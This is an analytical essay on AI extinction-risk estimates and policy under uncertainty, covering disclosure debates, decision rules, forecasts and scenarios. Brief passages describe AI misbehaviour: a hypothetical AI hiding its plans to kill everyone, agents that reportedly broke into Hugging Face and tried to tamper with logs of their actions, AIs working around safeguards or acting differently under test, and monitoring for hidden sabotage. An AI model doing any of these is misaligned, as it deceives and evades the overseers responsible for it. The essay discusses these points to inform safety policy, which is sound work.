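Talking Points Memo mocked AI insiders for introducing themselves by their numbers, as in "I'm an over 10% guy". Yudkowsky has similarly complained that people use p(doom) like an astrological sign. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the September episode pushed opinion in the field toward the extremes. He worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons but thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he feels this leaves him very little room between the two sides. He expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers".

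Both observations come from people involved in the argument. Neither shows that a percentage divides people more than the statement "AI could kill everyone" does, and people also took sides over Coxon, who gave no percentage. Field's survey had already found AI experts split into two camps, so the numbers may mostly reveal existing divisions.

### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Harford says the AI industry is distracting people from risks including nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics. Talking Points Memo is more concerned about lesser AI disasters, such as a rogue system taking over the Pacific Northwest's power grid and locking everyone out. That would be terrible, but it seems minor compared with human extinction.

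Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

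This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But the experiments tested headlines, not probabilities, and did not measure whether people worried less about nuclear war. Legislators also have limited time, however many things they worry about. When Solender wrote on September 11, the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election.

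### Who benefits from the number?

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion. The company therefore had a documented financial interest, but that doesn't show that Hubinger wrote his post to serve it.

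Coxon's known interests are mixed. He told Axios he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI (*Scoop*, 2026). He had criticized both companies. Lambert writes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects he also asked safety groups to spread the news. Lambert considers this normal practice, not a conspiracy.

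If the number was marketing, it had obvious drawbacks. Moreno used it against Anthropic while the company was preparing its share sale. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport accused the company of recklessness, supported a boycott and suggested that Congress act.

Insiders also have reasons to keep quiet. Nolan points out that companies must disclose risks, perhaps including existential risks, to investors before going public, so an employee's offhand percentage could create legal trouble. Coxon alleges that executives soften their language for the press. Some academics interviewed by Field and colleagues feared ridicule.

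A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker was talking about Coxon, who drew this criticism even though he had left out the number.

People who object to the numbers have interests too. Lambert supports AI models that anyone can download, and says he feels exposed because a panic could lead to restrictions on them. His interest is no reason to dismiss his argument, just as Anthropic's share sale is no reason to dismiss Hubinger's.

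### What do people hear when there is no number?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what this meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and found they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

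Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers understand them as intended. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) publishes a table in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood such phrases. Readers typically placed them closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

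AI companies use similar phrases. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and another executive warned Congress of a "real possibility" that AI would make biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. One legislator could take that phrase to mean 5% and another 60%.

Careful official wording can also reassure people more than its writers intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was an internal reviewer of the report, and his later figure does not contradict it, because his figure covers superintelligence over the next decade. But someone who had read only the report might have concluded that Anthropic's safety staff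 were not very worried.

The main argument for disclosure is that people who may have to bear a risk have a claim to know how large its creators think it is, even if the creators are wrong. Hubinger's 10% estimate is good evidence of what one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers believes, though it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. Amodei has said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

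A single post is a haphazard way to disclose what a company's staff believe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but outsiders can't check this from his post. An anonymous survey of the whole company could show whether he is right.

A number is also easier to challenge. A critic can ask Hubinger why he didn't say 1%, and readers will notice if he changes his figure to 3% next year. Verbal estimates can change without anyone noticing. On CNN, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei said there was some chance things would go wrong but that it was "not all that high". He may have meant the 25% he had given before or something much lower.

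In an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, Amodei said he used to give unconditional probabilities but now thinks "10%" sounds too much like a roll of the dice. He prefers to describe paths, saying the danger is very low if the industry takes the right ones but could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones.

His answer makes it clear that people can affect the outcome, but it doesn't show which path he expects the industry to take. Suppose he puts the danger at 1% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. An overall risk of 10% would then mean he gives the wrong path about a 23% chance, while 25% would mean about 62%.

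## How can decisions be made without an agreed probability?

Two people can agree on what to do even if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 50%. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of a safety measure and f the fraction of the risk the measure would remove. On average the measure prevents a loss of f × p × L, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than c/(fL).

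Suppose a measure costs 0.1% of L and removes 10% of the risk. It is worthwhile if p is above 1%. Both people's estimates are above 1%, so they can agree to adopt the measure without agreeing on p.

### When the number still matters

The threshold rises with the cost of the measure and falls with its effectiveness. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of L | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if p is above |
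|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | 0.005% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Stricter testing | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| A long pause | 5% | 50% | 10% |

The people at 2% and 50% agree about testing but not about the pause. The two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 would agree only about the reporting rules. They would disagree about testing as well as the pause, because their medians of 0.12% and 20% are on either side of 1%.

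People can also disagree about f. If the pause removed only 5% of the risk, because developers in other countries carried on, the threshold would be 100% and the pause would never be worthwhile.

L is also a problem, because counting the lives of all future generations makes it so large that almost any measure passes, even if p is one in a billion. Many people distrust a calculation that lets such a tiny chance outweigh everything else. The calculation also gives little guidance, since the same L applies to any small chance that the measure itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

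### Acting on a range of probabilities

People who think the evidence can't support a single figure, as Knight thought of some economic questions, can use an imprecise probability. This is a range or set of probabilities. A government might decide that it can't rule out anything from 0.12% to 20%. It then needs a rule for choosing between policies whose merits depend on which probability in that range is right.

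The next table continues the example, with extinction counted as a loss of 1,000. Each figure in the last three columns is the cost of the policy plus the expected loss from the remaining risk.

| Option | Cost | Risk removed | Total if p is 0.12% | Total if p is 3% | Total if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 1.2 | 30 | 200 |
| Stricter testing | 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 28 | 181 |
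| A long pause | 50 | 50% | 50.6 | 65 | 150 |
| A badly enforced ban | 60 | 20% | 61.0 | 84 | 220 |

One rule is to judge each option by its worst case. All four do worst when p is 20%, and the pause then has the lowest total, so under this rule the government should pause. The usual objection is that only the highest probability affects the decision. If the top of the range were 10%, the government would choose testing instead. One very worried expert could therefore determine the policy, however many skeptics disagreed.

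The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if no probability in the range makes it the best one. Doing nothing is best below 1%, testing is best from 1% to about 12%, and the pause is best above that. The rule therefore eliminates only the ban and permits the other three options, so it gives little help to a minister who has to choose one.

Levi's rule can also permit a series of choices that is plainly bad. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on the same event. The first wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% may turn down each bet in turn, because each has an expected loss at some probability in that range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities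 reply that people can plan their choices as a set, but this works only if they know what choices are coming.

A compromise is to minimize maximum regret, the most by which an option could turn out worse than the best alternative. Testing could be at most 31 units worse, while the pause and doing nothing could each be about 50 worse, so this rule favors testing. However, adding a third option that nobody wants can change how the rule ranks the other two.

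All three rules depend on who sets the range of probabilities. A government that can't justify an estimate of 3% may find it just as hard to justify an upper limit of 20%.

### Precaution when delay is also dangerous

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same problem. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a stronger version, nobody should go ahead with a potentially dangerous technology until someone has shown that it is safe.

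When delay can also do serious harm, the stronger version of the principle, taken literally, would forbid both building the technology and holding it back. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so many people could die if it were postponed. They also warn that a government could abuse a power to slow AI research, for example by applying it to every company except a favored one.

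Defenders of a pause can point out that it can be reversed, unlike extinction. That is a good reason to give extra weight to permanent losses, but a pause can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, rejects a precautionary shutdown in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But someone who cares a lot about the benefits might wait ten years for them if the risk were 20%. Vermeer's conclusion depends on the risk being fairly low or the shutdown being permanent, so it doesn't avoid the question of probability.

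Waiting for better evidence is also a decision. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis and two co-authors warn that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. For instance, officials may know that AI can help with some kinds of hacking but be unable to estimate how many more attacks there will be.

### Forecasts of smaller disasters

One substitute for a probability of extinction is to forecast smaller disasters, as the project that Harford describes does. The project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), puts the same questions to four leading AI models and reports the median answer, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These were its forecasts on September 10, where a catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people.

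| Event | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts on the LEAP panel had given 2% in response to a similar question a few months earlier. Harford's slightly lower figure for 2050 came two weeks after the launch and may differ because AIRO updates its forecasts regularly.

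AIRO also covers harms such as cyber incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. LEAP covers even smaller events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 15% chance by 2031, so the forecasters will get some feedback within a few years.

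That feedback may not tell them much about extinction. LEAP's forecasters mostly expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Unlike with asteroids, no known law connects these events with the largest disasters.

AI forecasters also have weaknesses, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now match top humans on ordinary questions, but nobody has tested them over decades. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

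A policymaker also needs to know what would happen if a government adopted a policy. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a real government, so even good results on Freeciv would leave some doubt about forecasts of AI policy.

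### Scenarios in place of odds

A planner can also ask how a catastrophe could happen without estimating how likely it is. A 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer took this approach. His team doubted that forecasts of extinction help policymakers, so they tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed by using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

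They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. People would probably also survive ordinary global warming, since they could move toward the poles. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered pathogens, or from the large-scale release of industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

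In every scenario, the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought the attempt would fail if any one of these requirements were not met, but found it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This gives governments specific things to watch and protect without a p(doom). Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, fewer nuclear weapons and more AI safety research. However, the study considered threats that people already understand, and a superintelligence might invent others. It also counted only the death of every human as extinction, which excludes futures where people survive but permanently lose control.

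A group at Harvard's Belfer Center has used a related method, the "pre-mortem", in which planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist in the group, described the exercise in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The group imagined terrorists using AI in an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. He can tell companies which weaknesses to fix first without knowing when an attack will happen.

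Harford gives an example of what a numerical forecast can leave out. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what kind of machine would supply it. Even if its forecast had been perfectly accurate, the company could still have failed to anticipate laptops and game consoles.

### Acting when AI reaches a stated ability

Under a capability threshold, a company or government agrees in advance to take some action once AI can do a particular thing. People don't have to agree on when that will happen to support the rule. Someone who expects it to take 30 years loses little by accepting a rule that applies only once AI can do it.

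Forecasts can help set the threshold. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarizes a study of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed certain tests, such as matching teams of experts at solving virology problems. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which would justify fairly expensive safeguards.

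Setting a threshold still requires a judgment about risk, because somebody has to decide which ability is dangerous enough to require action. People may also disagree about whether AI has reached the threshold, as they might over the one Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed. A model's behavior in tests doesn't always predict what it will do afterwards, as Régis and her co-authors point out, so a threshold based on tests could trigger action too late.

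### Policies that pay off on many views

Chan and colleagues don't claim to know whether an intelligence explosion will happen. They recommend that governments prepare now, because normal policymaking would be too slow once one had begun. Some of the preparations would take effect only if the evidence called for it.

They first want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. The leading developers would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors are based at power plants. This information would be useful whoever is right, because it could calm fears and save governments from imposing costly restrictions if r is below 1, and give them some warning if r is above 1.

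Other proposals would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled. Better medical countermeasures would help against natural epidemics. Sharing information about incidents could make conflict between countries less likely, and emergency plans for mass unemployment could be useful in an ordinary recession.

Disaster planners reason the same way. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes how specialists divide a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. A town can strengthen its buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will come. Régis and her co-authors discuss a guide for policymakers that applies this idea to AI. The guide recommends that governments reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and stay able to change course.

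Even people who think extinction is very unlikely support some of these measures. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) blames recent incidents with "rogue" AI mostly on poor oversight and engineering. It still calls for outside audits, confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability and public funding for tests of high-risk models.

But this agreement covers only the less burdensome measures. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider limits on how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit could sacrifice a lot if the skeptics are right, and agreeing on audits doesn't settle whether to impose it. Governments can still make that decision easier later by developing ways to verify a slowdown before they need one.

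### Who has to justify what?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a government must be able to explain to the public any forecast it uses to justify burdensome restrictions. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because others can ignore the odds, but people have to obey laws. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

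They consider this especially important when a policy burdens some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models. The companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger, and "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is a weak reason to give them.

One reply is that inaction needs justifying too. A government that lets companies build superintelligence exposes everyone, including people who never agreed to it, to whatever risk it carries. Reasonable people also disagree about whether that risk is negligible.

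*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks first, while most people have had no such say over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the passenger knows roughly how dangerous the jump is, but nobody knows how dangerous AI is.

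Their principle is a strong objection to an expensive law that rests on one person's p(doom), but a weaker one to a law that officials can defend in other ways, for instance by showing that it is cheap, would also prevent more ordinary harms, or would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. States also commonly require people who impose risks on others to prove that their activities are safe. For example, a drug company has to test a new medicine before selling it, and the regulator isn't expected to prove beforehand that the medicine is dangerous.

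### Should companies have to calculate the risk?

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they release one. He had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

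He and three of his students call this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to dev.ua, Compton put the chance at slightly less than one in three million. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, gave the figure as slightly less than three in a million, about nine times higher.

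Tegmark argues that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He thinks companies would face political pressure to adopt safety measures if several of them calculated the risk in the same way. The calculation he demands would also require a company to state its assumptions, so that outsiders could challenge them.

Other dangerous industries already work to numerical limits. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one serious reactor core accident per 10,000 years of operation. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

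By these standards even low estimates of the risk from AI are high. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, only half the nuclear benchmark, for an event that would kill everyone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the 272 experts surveyed put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes estimates like these as far above the levels of risk that safety standards normally tolerate. But LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so a regulator would have to define the outcome before setting a limit.

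The larger problem is that AI lacks the data behind the other industries' numbers. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Nuclear engineers do similar calculations, which they can check against roughly 20,000 reactor-years of experience. That experience includes five core meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one in 4,000 reactor-years, so calculated risks can be too low even in a mature industry.

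Nobody has comparable failure rates for methods of controlling a superintelligence, and the safeguards may not be independent. If one AI monitors another, both may have the same flaw. Unlike a cracked pipe, an AI might also work around its safeguards. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Tegmark's 90% therefore can't be as well supported as Compton's figure, which came from well-understood physics.

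A law could still require a company to show that the risk is below some limit before it builds a superintelligence. As long as nobody can calculate that risk, the law would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove their technology safe might welcome the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask the government to justify it first.

Companies could calculate some narrower risks now. They could hide deliberate sabotage in an AI's work and count how often their monitoring misses it. If it missed one attempt in 100, a regulator could require them to reduce that to one in 1,000. The result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the testers had thought of, and only to AI systems that behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test.
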